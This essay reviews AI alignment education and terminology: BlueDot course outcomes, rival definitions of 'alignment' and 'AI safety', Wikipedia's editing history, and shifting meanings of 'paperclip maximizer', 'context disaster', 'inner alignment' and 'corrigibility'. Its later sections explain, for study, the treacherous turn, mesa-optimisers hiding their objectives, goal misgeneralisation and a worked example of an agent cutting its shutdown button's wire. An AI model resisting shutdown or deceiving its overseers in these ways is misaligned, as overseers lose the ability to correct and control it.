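BlueDot has published attendance figures for several rounds of the alignment course. Jones's curriculum retrospective contains the figures for March 2023 and March 2024, and *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) contains those for June 2024.

| Round | Attended the last session on the readings | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 44% (best estimate) | 17% |
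| March 2024 | 74% | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

The second retrospective gives 71% instead of 74% for March 2024. Jones thought attendance fell slightly in June because the new session had made the course a week longer.

Jones compares these figures with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. That standard is easy to beat, because most of those courses accept anyone who signs up, while BlueDot selects applicants and puts them in small groups that expect them to attend. University tutorials are a fairer comparison. Jones puts typical attendance there at 30% to 60%, and the 2024 rounds still did better.

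In the March 2024 round, attendance fell from 74% to 54% when the readings ended and the projects began, which was also when the organisers moved people into new groups. Several participants and facilitators called the regrouping a mistake, and one facilitator reported that the new groups were much less engaged. The organisers stopped regrouping people. The drop suggests that many people had kept coming partly for the others in their group, but the project phase also required more independent work, which may have put some off.

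### Terms, views and careers

Courses might teach people the field's terms, change their views, or lead them to do useful work. The organisers have some evidence on all three, with the most detail on careers.

The retrospectives' evidence that participants learned the terms is mostly participants' own impressions. One person who had worked through the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings and other material felt able to follow the vocabulary and the main threat scenarios, and more confident about asking questions. The BlueDot co-founder writes that people regularly told the team the course had raised the level of job interviews at leading alignment organisations. These reports are plausible, but they don't show how many participants could, for example, tell a misspecified reward from a misgeneralised goal. The co-founder mentions tests and coursework as ways to measure learning, but the retrospectives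 rely on ratings, attendance and projects.

Ratings also leave out people who have stopped reading. Suppose 100 people start a course and the 74 who finish rate the last text 4.35 on average. If the other 26 would have given it 3, the average for everyone would have been 4.0. Jones partly avoided this problem in the final survey of the March 2024 round by sending it to everybody who had been offered a place, including those who dropped out early. The survey asked what people had found most valuable and what wasn't great. Respondents praised the readings and exercises in 63% of responses and the group discussions in 50%. Jones doesn't give the number of responses or the share from dropouts, who were probably less likely to reply.

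There is less evidence on whether the course changed people's views. In one activity, participants showed where they stood on statements about AI, and Jones found that they "agreed probably too much" for a lively discussion. They may have become convinced during the course or applied because they already held those views. The organisers could find out by putting the same statements in the application form and the final survey. They would also need answers from dropouts, since people who weren't convinced by the readings may be the first to leave.

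The organisers tracked careers more carefully. In 2022, 450 people applied and 342 received places. The team judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it sent alumni a survey and searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs. It found 123 people, or 36%, working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105.

The course can't be credited with all 105, because 85 had already told the organisers they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or hadn't made a plan. The organisers write in one passage that they believe "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but in another they count all 20. They also believe the course helped the 85 find suitable jobs sooner.

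The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is roughly £1,430 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even the higher figure is modest if the course caused someone to change careers. But these estimates rest partly on alumni's accounts of what they would otherwise have done, and many alumni presumably felt grateful to the course. AI safety jobs also grew in number over those two years. The team could have run the same search for the 108 applicants without places. They weren't a random group, but if 20% of them had entered the field anyway, the course's effect would look much smaller.

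A full-time job in AI safety also doesn't show that someone's work is useful. The projects are slightly better evidence, though a good course project is still far from research that makes AI safer. According to the organisers, 42% of submitted projects were high quality in March 2024 and 56% in June. Given the submission rates, the share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from about 15% to 28%.

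BlueDot has since grown much larger. In an undated description, BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022, and its current course page lists more than 10,000. These totals include its other courses and don't show how many people finished.

### Does the course narrow the field?

When the course was new, some people already working on AI safety doubted it was needed. They had read the original posts and papers and formed their own picture of the problem, and they expected other serious people to do the same. The co-founder concedes that people willing to do this are likely to become successful researchers. But even very able people lose time assembling their own curriculum, and they may miss the most important texts. The co-founder also argues that outsiders who can see what the field has produced can better criticise it or notice what is missing.

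Other critics feared the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire people to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants sincerely wanted to work on safety. After ChatGPT came out, they also thought a course would add little extra attention. The co-founder admits that these answers didn't satisfy everyone.

The co-founder also acknowledges that whoever writes a curriculum is "framing the problems in your field as you see them", and sees a benefit in everyone "singing from the same hymn sheet". The co-founder considers total consensus on a curriculum impossible, and expects people who disagree to respond with criticism that moves the field forward. That is a reasonable hope for experts, but beginners are poorly placed to notice that a subject is missing. If thousands of them take the same course, a decision to drop agent foundations could affect how many people ever consider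 working on it.

The course includes dissent on the subjects it covers. Ngo told readers of his more advanced Alignment 201 curriculum not to assume a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction. One of the four core texts on interpretability in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* is "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", and three of the five optional texts have equally skeptical titles. The core texts on learning from human feedback in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* include one on the method's problems. Jones at least told participants that the course had gaps, in a post called *What we didn't cover in our October 2024 AI Alignment course*.

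These critics mostly dispute whether a method works. The course has less room for people who doubt that advanced AI is a serious danger. Its current page is aimed at technical people who want to make AI safe. BlueDot says there that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and offers introductions to hiring managers. In the March 2024 survey, about 1% of responses contained complaints that the course was too focused on careers. Jones replied that learning about careers in AI safety counts as education, and that the course's description made its purpose clear.

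The organisers' advice on discussion may have more effect than the reading list. Jones found that groups made more progress when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked why it might fail or whether it would be useful. This is probably good training for future researchers. But somebody who spends most of the discussion improving proposals gets less practice at deciding which ones to abandon, and a newcomer choosing what to work on needs to make that decision first.

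## How reference works define AI alignment

BlueDot Impact's course and LessWrong's wiki define "alignment" differently. BlueDot's *What is AI alignment?* defines it as making AI systems try to do what their creators intend. LessWrong's *AI Alignment* uses the term for the whole research topic of how to develop very advanced machine intelligences so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". A system that tries to do what its creators intend but fails could meet BlueDot's definition but not LessWrong's.

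BlueDot's wording is close to a definition that Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published in April 2018. He called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano counts an AI as aligned if it buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, even if the operator actually prefers oranges, since it is trying to get what the operator wants. An aligned AI could even build an unaligned one by mistake.

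Wikipedia's article describes alignment as steering AI systems toward the intended goals, preferences or ethical principles of a person or group, and calls a system aligned if it "advances the intended objectives". AISafety.info's *What is AI alignment?* informally defines alignment as making an AI's goals match "some target set of values", such as its creators'. *Alignment*, an entry in an academic handbook, defines the aim as AI systems that are aligned with human intentions and values, and splits this into a normative question about what people really want and a technical question about how to give a system those goals.

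The definitions differ on whom the system should be aligned with, whether its intentions or its results matter, and whether it also has to be competent.

| Source | Date | Aligned with whom | Intention or outcome | Must it be competent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | April 2018 | Its operator | Intention | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Undated | Its creators | Intention | No |
| LessWrong | Arbital text, latest edit February 2025 | Nobody in particular; results must be good | Outcome | Yes |
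| Wikipedia | 2025 or later | A person or group | Outcome | Yes |
| AISafety.info | December 2025 | Any chosen set of values | Intention | No |
| Academic handbook | Undated | Humans, individually or collectively | Unclear | Unclear |

### Three systems

Three invented systems show how much these differences matter.

- **The fraud assistant.** A swindler asks a chatbot for emails that will persuade pensioners to hand over their savings. The chatbot tries to give him exactly what he wants, and succeeds. Its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, but the training didn't work.
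- **The rota program.** A hospital and the program's developer both want every ward staffed. The program tries to do this, misreads the date of a public holiday and leaves one ward without nurses overnight.
- **The lorry router.** A haulage firm wants the fastest legal routes. The software, which its developer built for this purpose, sends 40 lorries a night through a village. The firm is delighted and the villagers can't sleep.

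LessWrong's definition is about far more capable systems than these, but the same test applies to them.

| Definition | Fraud assistant | Rota program | Lorry router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| BlueDot Impact | Not aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| LessWrong | Not aligned | Not aligned | Depends on what counts as good |
| Wikipedia | Depends on whose objectives count | Not aligned | Depends on whose objectives count |
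| AISafety.info | Depends on whose values count | Aligned | Depends on whose values count |
| Academic handbook | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Christiano's definition is the only one under which all three systems are aligned. This is consistent with his view, because he never claimed that alignment was enough to make AI safe. Someone who wants to stop fraud can call the chatbot aligned and still want to take it away from the swindler.

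The fraud assistant's operator and developer also have different intentions. The assistant is misaligned under BlueDot's definition because its developer never intended it to help with fraud. A chatbot that spied on its users because its developer had secretly built it to do so would be aligned under BlueDot's definition, but under Christiano's it would not be aligned with the users who operate it.

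It is hard to tell from outside whether the rota program meant well, because a program that misread the date could produce the same rota as one that didn't care about the ward. Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise" and that nobody quite knew how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. Developers can't settle the question by looking at what they trained the system to do, because it may have learned to pursue something else. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to have as many children as possible.

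AISafety.info explains alignment with an imaginary AI that keeps its goals separate from its beliefs about the world, so its goals can match yours even when its beliefs are wrong. The site notes that today's leading systems don't seem to work this way, so it is unclear whether they can be aligned in this sense. The site still calls ChatGPT mostly aligned with OpenAI's intended values, because ChatGPT could produce abuse but usually doesn't.

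A definition based on outcomes avoids guessing at motives, but a system can meet it by luck. The rota program did no harm if the unstaffed ward happened to be empty that night. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes are good, and the haulage firm and the villagers would disagree. Some researchers therefore distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also covers its effects on everyone else. The router's developer could fix a failure of direct alignment with better software, but the villagers probably need a rule about lorries at night.

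### How editors handle the disagreement

BlueDot's staff choose one meaning of "alignment" and mention that some people call it intent alignment. This suits a course, where participants need to understand each other for a few weeks, but it suits a general reference work less well because readers will soon meet people who use the word in other ways.

Yudkowsky's text on LessWrong defines AI alignment using the terms "good" and "advanced agent", which it describes as placeholders for complicated ideas that people still debate. It defines the field very broadly, including estimates of how quickly an AI might gain abilities after it passes certain thresholds.

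Yudkowsky thinks the rival term "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He objects to "AI safety" because it makes good outcomes sound like an extra. He argues that engineers don't have a separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge.

Christiano's definition is in a post on the same website, but the wiki page's main text doesn't mention it. A member who preferred his definition could add it as a lens, but no one has. The page also isn't a very good guide to further reading. It still says that no good introductory article exists, and it recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to people who know nothing about the subject.

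AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* gives the most helpful treatment, a list of the term's senses. It says that "AI alignment" often means intent alignment, but that other people use it for the broader problem of making powerful AI go well. According to the entry, the reasoning behind the broader use is that if nobody can control a superintelligence that isn't on our side, making AI safe comes down to getting it on our side.

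According to AISafety.info's introductory series, the meaning of "alignment" depends on the system under discussion. When people talk about aligning today's chatbots, they usually mean preventing visible misbehaviour, such as slurs or advice on disposing of a corpse. A company can do fairly well at that without knowing how to keep a smarter-than-human system safe.

### Wikipedia's rules and its article

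Wikipedia's article may reach more newcomers than any of the other definitions. *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, a LessWrong post by one of the article's main contributors, reports that the article had about 20,000 unique readers in a month. That matches the highest figure AISafety.info's team gave for its entire site in 2023. The post adds that most Wikipedia readers spend less than a minute on the page, so the opening matters far more than the rest.

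The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's contributors, explains that neutrality on Wikipedia means faithfully summarizing the best available sources, in proportion to what they contain. Editors are therefore not supposed to choose the definition they think best, and they may not add original ideas or analysis. They argue about which sources to use and how, rather than about what is true. They prefer published secondary sources, which discuss other people's work, and settle disagreements on each article's talk page.

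In August 2020, Wikipedia's article on AI alignment was still called "AI control problem" and covered alignment as one part of control. On the article's talk page, *Talk:AI alignment*, an editor called SoerenMind, who had worked in four AI safety labs, proposed a separate article on alignment. SoerenMind argued that researchers now saw control and alignment as complementary, because people can achieve either one without the other.

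Johncdraper supported the plan but warned that there was little on alignment in peer-reviewed journals or books, and that conference papers, forum papers and preprints might not be enough to justify a new page. Rolf H Nelson pointed out that good sources supported conflicting terminologies, so editors would have to "use our own judgement". He also asked how a reader would know which of two articles to open. The neutrality rule can't settle which term to use when equally respectable sources disagree.

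The editors eventually revised the existing article. In February 2021 David Gerard complained that it relied on many preprints that had not been peer-reviewed, which made it seem "puffed-up". SoerenMind removed many of them, along with the claims that depended on them. Others stayed, each alongside a secondary source, because some of the field's most respected papers had appeared only as preprints. One was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which SoerenMind called the field's most cited paper.

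By June 2022 the article had its present title, but much of the text still suited the old one. SoerenMind proposed rewriting the opening to focus mainly on alignment, and nobody objected. In 2023 the article defined alignment research as work to steer AI systems towards "their designers' intended goals and interests", and added that some definitions also require broader goals such as human values. The current opening replaces the designers with a person or group, and includes ethical principles in the main definition.

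Under the 2023 wording, the fraud assistant was misaligned because its designers didn't want it to help swindlers. Under the current wording, the answer depends on whether the reader takes the relevant person to be the designer or the swindler. A May 2024 copy of the talk page has no discussion of the change in wording.

Readers also had trouble with the definition. In August 2022 one reader offered the editors an "actual example of the alignment problem". The reader had asked a language model for a story about a paraplegic turtle whose aunt wants to kill him, and the model had written one. Another reader replied that the example would confuse people. Under Christiano's definition, it shows a system doing what its user wanted.

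Most of the contributors named in the LessWrong post came from the field, including Richard Ngo and two people from the Center for AI Safety. This probably made the article more accurate, but it also let people with a stake in the subject choose the sources. The talk page carries a notice that one contributor may have cited their own work. One LessWrong commenter feared the opposite problem and gave a 93% chance that the neutrality rule would let weasel words into the article. They also gave a 15% chance that the opening would become unreadable.

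Wikipedia's sourcing rule is especially awkward for a field whose early ideas were so often developed on forums. In June 2025 Wikipedia's editors debated whether to delete the article on inner alignment, a term that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had popularised. In *Inner alignment* (2025), one editor argues that the idea began on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum but has since reached peer-reviewed publications. Another calls the article "an advertisement for an ideology", with sources ranging from LessWrong to LinkedIn. The rule keeps out ideas that only a few enthusiasts take seriously, but it also delays useful ones until somebody publishes them in a source that Wikipedia accepts.

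### What "AI safety" should cover

The term "AI safety" raises similar problems, and the three systems again get different results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it to cover malicious misuse and malfunction. By that definition, the fraud assistant isn't safe, and neither is the rota program if it often makes such mistakes. The lorry router may well count as safe, because it works as designed and its owner isn't malicious.

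*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) nearly reverses this. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment when nobody is attacking or abusing it. Under this definition, the swindler's emails are a security problem, while the lorries that keep the village awake are a safety problem because nobody intended that harm.

The critique *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the term "AI safety" can hide some harms. Safety, as people commonly use the word, doesn't seem to require developers to be open about their systems. A system could therefore be called "safe" even if it changes society in harmful ways that are hard to see. For example, if software offered worse loans to people from one district, none of them might notice.

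The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, ask which concept would be best to have, instead of only recording how people use the term. They contrast two:

- On the Safety Conception, AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, whatever the kind of harm.
- On the Catastrophic Conception, it is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. They cite MIRI and Ngo as examples of people who present the field this way.

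They prefer the Safety Conception. It puts research on bias, privacy and misinformation in the same field as research on extinction, so people have to compare projects on their merits and can't dismiss one as belonging to another subject. This is a good argument against using a definition to exclude people. But the most extreme risks still need a name, and people who work on them have already lost one because its meaning broadened.

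*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, describes how the use of the term "AI safety" has changed. Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted it partly to make their concern more respectable, since the term also covered things like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. This worked so well that some self-described AI safety researchers had no particular interest in extinction. Others then popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the original meaning. More recently, political opponents of AI regulation have linked "AI safety" with left-wing politics, and some people have switched to "AI security". The institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in 2025.

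AISafety.info's list includes a blunter term, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Yudkowsky and others use half in jest because milder terms keep coming to refer to smaller risks. The editors give the example of a US Senate hearing in which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as having called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

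### One definition or several

Christiano's 2018 post started a long argument about whether his definition was helpful or just favoured the problems he cared about. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah defended it because he thought that separating motivation from competence put the main urgent difficulty into a single subproblem. In his view, an AI that is trying to help may still make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause human extinction. Researchers can also work on motivation without first agreeing on what a perfect outcome would be.

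Wei Dai agreed that the split was useful but denied that all the urgent problems were on one side. A well-meaning AI might give people new powers so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up. It might also, at their request, produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Such an AI would be trying to do what people wanted, so under Christiano's definition it would be aligned, and the danger would look like a mere lack of competence. Wei Dai felt that using the word in Christiano's sense meant implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities. He suggested keeping "alignment" for the broad problem, as on Arbital, and using "motivation" for the narrow one.

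Christiano replied that most people who talked about alignment already meant the narrow problem, so it should keep the name, and that the broad problem could be called "beneficial AI". But he accepted part of the criticism, and regretted writing that he liked broader definitions less because they included problems he thought much less urgent. He thought it was bad to use a definition to rank research, and conceded that choosing a definition for an established term was "a bit loaded".

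Shah's argument shows that researchers need a fixed name for the narrow problem, but "intent alignment" would do just as well. Wei Dai worries about which problem gets the famous name, and that choice can affect what people want to work on. The former research director recalls a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the former director calls "alignment" a "dangerous word" because its several uses lead to important confusions.

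A paper or course can reasonably use a single definition if it labels it, for example as "intent alignment". Editors of a general reference work have a stronger reason to list several, because their readers will go on to read writers who use different definitions. One supporter of the broad definition later wrote that they had apparently lost the argument, but LessWrong's page still uses it. Wei Dai had warned that someone who has learned the broad meaning could hear that a researcher is optimistic about alignment and conclude that the whole problem of making AI turn out well is easier than the researcher thinks it is.

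## Four terms that changed

Editors can list the meanings of a word that people use in several ways at once, such as "alignment". It is harder to help someone who opens a ten-year-old post and assumes its author used a term as people do now. "Paperclip maximizer", "context disaster", "inner alignment" and "corrigibility" have all changed meaning since people first wrote about them, and editors and researchers have handled the changes differently.

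### Paperclip maximizer

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate people, but it could use their atoms to make paperclips. In the popular version, somebody gave it this task. In *Let's make paperclips!*, an undated post on his academic website, Venkat Arun calls it a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks readers to imagine giving an AI the single objective of manufacturing paperclips.

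The moral of that version is to be careful what you ask for. Yudkowsky says he meant instead that an AI's internal processes might settle on a goal that seems completely arbitrary to humans, even if its developers gave it a different one. A better instruction wouldn't prevent this.

LessWrong's editors eventually renamed their page to fit. GreaterWrong, another site that displays LessWrong's pages, preserves the September 2020 text as *Paperclip Maximizer*. It explains that paperclips are just an illustration, chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight. By April 2023 the page had become GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, and the AI it described valued "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Nobody would ask for those, so readers are less likely to imagine that the AI was given a foolish instruction.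 A historical note explains the old name and the intended lesson.

Raymond Arnold seems to have done most of this in two edits, according to the revision history of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. His original note presented the intended lesson as a fact, and he later attributed it to Yudkowsky. He also changed who was credited with the idea. The old page credited Bostrom and dated the idea to 2003, the next version credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the current one credits Yudkowsky on a mailing list. The historical note doesn't mention this change.

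The renaming is also incomplete. The opening is about squiggles, but most of the explanation is still about paperclips. The second paragraph begins "This produces a thought experiment", but the sentence that "this" referred to is now in the note.

The new reading may not be the original one. Nobody used the term "inner alignment" in 2003, though Yudkowsky could have had the idea without the name. In another account of what he meant, he wrote only that a superintelligence might get the most of what it wants from a world that humans would consider nearly worthless. That would be true whether its goal came from a bad instruction or from training that went wrong.

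Yudkowsky's own Arbital page, *Paperclip maximizer*, is equally neutral. It defines an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. A million paperclips that last an hour are worth as much to it as a thousand that last a thousand hours. The page doesn't specify how the agent acquired this goal. LessWrong imported the page with the rest of Arbital, so the site now has a page under each name.

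Some readers questioned the new name in the comments on LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. One called the boundary between paperclips and squiggles arbitrary, and another asked whether every superintelligence with a badly learned goal was supposed to be a squiggle maximizer, or only some. Members also kept using the old name. In GreaterWrong's list of tagged posts, five posts written after the renaming have "paperclip" in their titles, and no title in the list contains "squiggle".

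A reader who knows only the popular version will conclude that developers need to word their requests carefully, while one who has seen only the squiggle version may also be misled, into assuming that every older writer who mentioned paperclips was talking about training.

### Context disaster

Arbital's *Context disaster* is about developers who see an AI behave well while it is weaker than they are and hope it will behave just as well later. A context disaster happens if that good behaviour doesn't lead to good outcomes once the AI is smarter or free to act. Yudkowsky compares judging the later AI by its earlier behaviour to drawing balls from one barrel and then making predictions about another.

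In his example, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it could give people heroin, and eventually it could fill the galaxies with molecular devices that meet its definition of happiness. These invented scores show how the same rule produces different results:

| Option | Smiles, as the AI counts them | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
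| Do its tasks well | 100 | +10 |
| Give people heroin | 1,000 | −50 |
| Build molecular smiley faces | 10³⁰ | −1,000 |

The AI always chooses the option with the most smiles. With only the first option available, it does good worth 10. When heroin becomes possible it does harm worth 50, although its goal hasn't changed. The longer text on GreaterWrong expresses this in mathematical terms. Let *V* be the value to people, with 0 for never running the AI. Disaster strikes when

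*E*[*V* | best option in the narrow set] > 0 > *E*[*V* | best option in the wide set],

where *E* is the expected value and "best" means best by the AI's own standard.

Yudkowsky calls this "more options, more problems". He also includes the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until nobody can stop it, and a catch-all category called "revving into the red". In one example of this last category, an AI gets smarter, starts to consider very strange hypotheses, and bases its decisions on tiny chances of enormous effects.

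LessWrong's editors left the old text unchanged and added an explanation in their reading list. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, "Current terminology would call this 'misgeneralization'." The editors then ask whether alignment that holds in training, when an AI is less smart, will carry over to deployment, when it is much smarter. This is a fair short summary, but a reader who looks up "misgeneralisation" will mostly find papers on goal misgeneralisation, which is a different and narrower idea.

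Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, by two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in a new environment, and its path *τ* must on average satisfy

*p*(*τ* | agents) > *p*(*τ* | devices).

The left side is the probability that some goal-seeking agent would take that path, and the right side is the probability that a program without a goal would. An agent that falls into a pit meets only the first condition. An agent that jumps every pit and reaches the end of the level without the coin it was meant to collect can meet both.

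Whether the goal is wrong depends on what the designers wanted. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, stresses that an AI can learn an unintended goal even when its designers specified the right one. Many of its examples were built to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is. The smile AI has a different problem, since its programmers specified the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and notes that both failures can happen in the same system.

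| Case | Context disaster? | Goal misgeneralisation? |
|---|---|---|
| The smile AI gains new options | Yes | No; it pursues the goal it was given |
| The coin moves and the agent runs past it | Only loosely; the agent is no smarter and has no new powers | Yes |
| An AI behaves well until nobody can stop it | Yes | Only if it learned the wrong goal; hiding it isn't part of the definition |
| An agent blunders in an unfamiliar level | No | No; its abilities failed |

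The difference affects what developers should do. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin agent did much better when 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also reports progress from a better choice of training environments. More varied training gives much less reassurance about an AI that behaves well because it knows people are watching. Someone who takes the LessWrong gloss to mean goal misgeneralisation could easily overestimate researchers' progress on Yudkowsky's problem.

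The two ideas do overlap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an AI that plans with a model of the world and a separate, faulty model of reward. If developers improve its model of the world, it will make fewer blunders but may pursue the wrong goal more competently.

The original entry still has a footnote from Arbital, preserved in Alignment Forum's *Context disaster*, that asks readers to suggest a better name.

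### Inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave "inner alignment" a narrow meaning. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

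Training is a search for a program that scores well. If the program it finds is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Alignment then requires both outer alignment, which means making the training objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment, which means making the mesa-optimiser's objective match the training objective.

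Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When its designers put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it goes to the red objects. It might have searched for a plan to reach something red, or it might just have a fixed habit of turning towards red. Nobody could tell which by watching it, but the difference matters for the 2019 definition.

| Definition | Agent that plans a route to red things | Agent with a habit of turning towards red |
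|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Inner alignment failure | Not an inner alignment failure |
| Wider use | Inner alignment failure | Inner alignment failure |
| Langosco and colleagues | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation, if its path looks goal-directed |

The wider use has some basis in the 2019 paper, which warned that a system's capabilities "might generalize while its objective does not". Many people took this as the definition and dropped the requirement for an internal search. Shah, for example, said in a podcast that inner alignment was about how an AI behaves when circumstances change, while mesa-optimisation was a claim about how its thinking is structured.

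Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, kept the narrow meaning and gave the wider problem its own name, objective robustness. He arranged the terms as a chain of implications:

1. If a mesa-optimiser is inner aligned, it has objective robustness, meaning that its apparent goal fits the training objective.
2. Objective robustness and outer alignment together give intent alignment.
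3. Intent alignment and capability robustness (continued competence in new situations) together mean that the AI won't take harmful actions.

An AI that is both inner and outer aligned could still be unsafe because it is incompetent, contrary to a common assumption. A system without an internal search can also be safe without being inner aligned.

In the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, one reader noticed that two of the definitions referred to each other, and Hubinger changed one. Another reader gave the example of an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and couldn't see how the researcher lacked capability robustness. Shah didn't expect a clear line between failures of objective and failures of capability, so he preferred not to separate them so sharply.

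John Wentworth proposed yet another meaning, in which inner alignment fails when training stops too soon and leaves an optimiser with a goal that already lowers its reward in training. A failure that appears only when the environment changes doesn't count, because better training on the old environment wouldn't have removed it. So an agent that did perfectly while every door was red is not inner misaligned, however it works internally.

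Hubinger's FAQ and LessWrong's page on squiggles also classify paperclip scenarios differently, because they describe different events. Hubinger classes "training a model to maximize paperclips" as an outer alignment problem, since the developers in his example chose paperclips as the training objective. In Yudkowsky's story the developers chose a different objective, and the page's historical note attributes the outcome to inner alignment.

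Alex Turner objects to dividing alignment into inner and outer. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises the plan he criticises in three steps: capture what people want in a loss function (the formula that scores an AI in training), train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about that loss function. He argues that each step contains a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a gap between an AI's goal and its loss function isn't necessarily a failure, because developers could use an imperfect loss function to produce an AI with good goals.

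The confusion has wasted newcomers' time. *Levels of goals and alignment* describes hearing about cases of inner misalignment, wondering how anyone had established that there was a mesa-optimiser, and discovering much later that the speakers had meant something else. Someone who knows only the wider meaning makes the reverse mistake and takes an experiment like the one with the coin as proof that a system contains an internal search.

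Researchers have partly solved the problem by using another term. Langosco and colleagues say in a footnote that they used to write "objective robustness failure" and took "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pairs outer alignment failure with goal misgeneralisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from mesa-optimisation, partly because a mesa-optimiser may hide its objective by design.

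### Corrigibility

The 2015 paper "Corrigibility", by Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors, began with a general idea. Besides accepting correction and shutdown, a corrigible AI doesn't deceive its programmers and keeps their safety measures working. To make part of this precise, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and listed what its utility function should do:

- make it shut down when somebody presses the button
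- give it no reason to prevent the press
- give it no reason to cause the press
- make it build only successors that also obey the button
- otherwise leave it to pursue its normal goal.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. It expects 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it cuts the button's wire, so it cuts the wire. If its designers also rewarded it with 10 for shutting down, it would have no reason to cut the wire, but it wouldn't give up even 0.1 to repair a broken one. Soares and his co-authors examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

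In 2017, Christiano used "corrigibility" for a broader disposition to help people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, and stay informed and in control. He thought a sufficiently corrigible AI would help its makers make it more corrigible, so even a roughly corrigible one might improve.

Arbital had separate pages for different parts of the problem. Its index credits the page on corrigibility to Soares and the more specific ones to Yudkowsky. One covers the shutdown problem, and another covers interruptibility, which requires that a system doesn't learn from interruptions to prevent future ones. A page on "fully updated deference" explains why uncertainty about morality wouldn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch.

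This last page raises a problem for the hope that an AI will accept correction just because it is unsure what people want. The AI might defer to them only until it believes it has learned enough.

LessWrong's editors later described corrigibility as letting people act when they discover they installed the wrong values, and called it "an unnatural property to build into an agent". They kept a separate entry for the "hard problem of corrigibility", which means getting an AI to regard itself as unfinished. That is closer to the disposition Christiano described than to a shutdown button, but he was much more hopeful that an AI with a real wish to help would also have it.

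Later work continued in both directions. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. He used the narrower name, "the shutdown problem". The same year Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, which makes sense only if the word means more than obeying a button. *The Veto Variable* treats people's power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, which is close to the 2015 concern but under another name.

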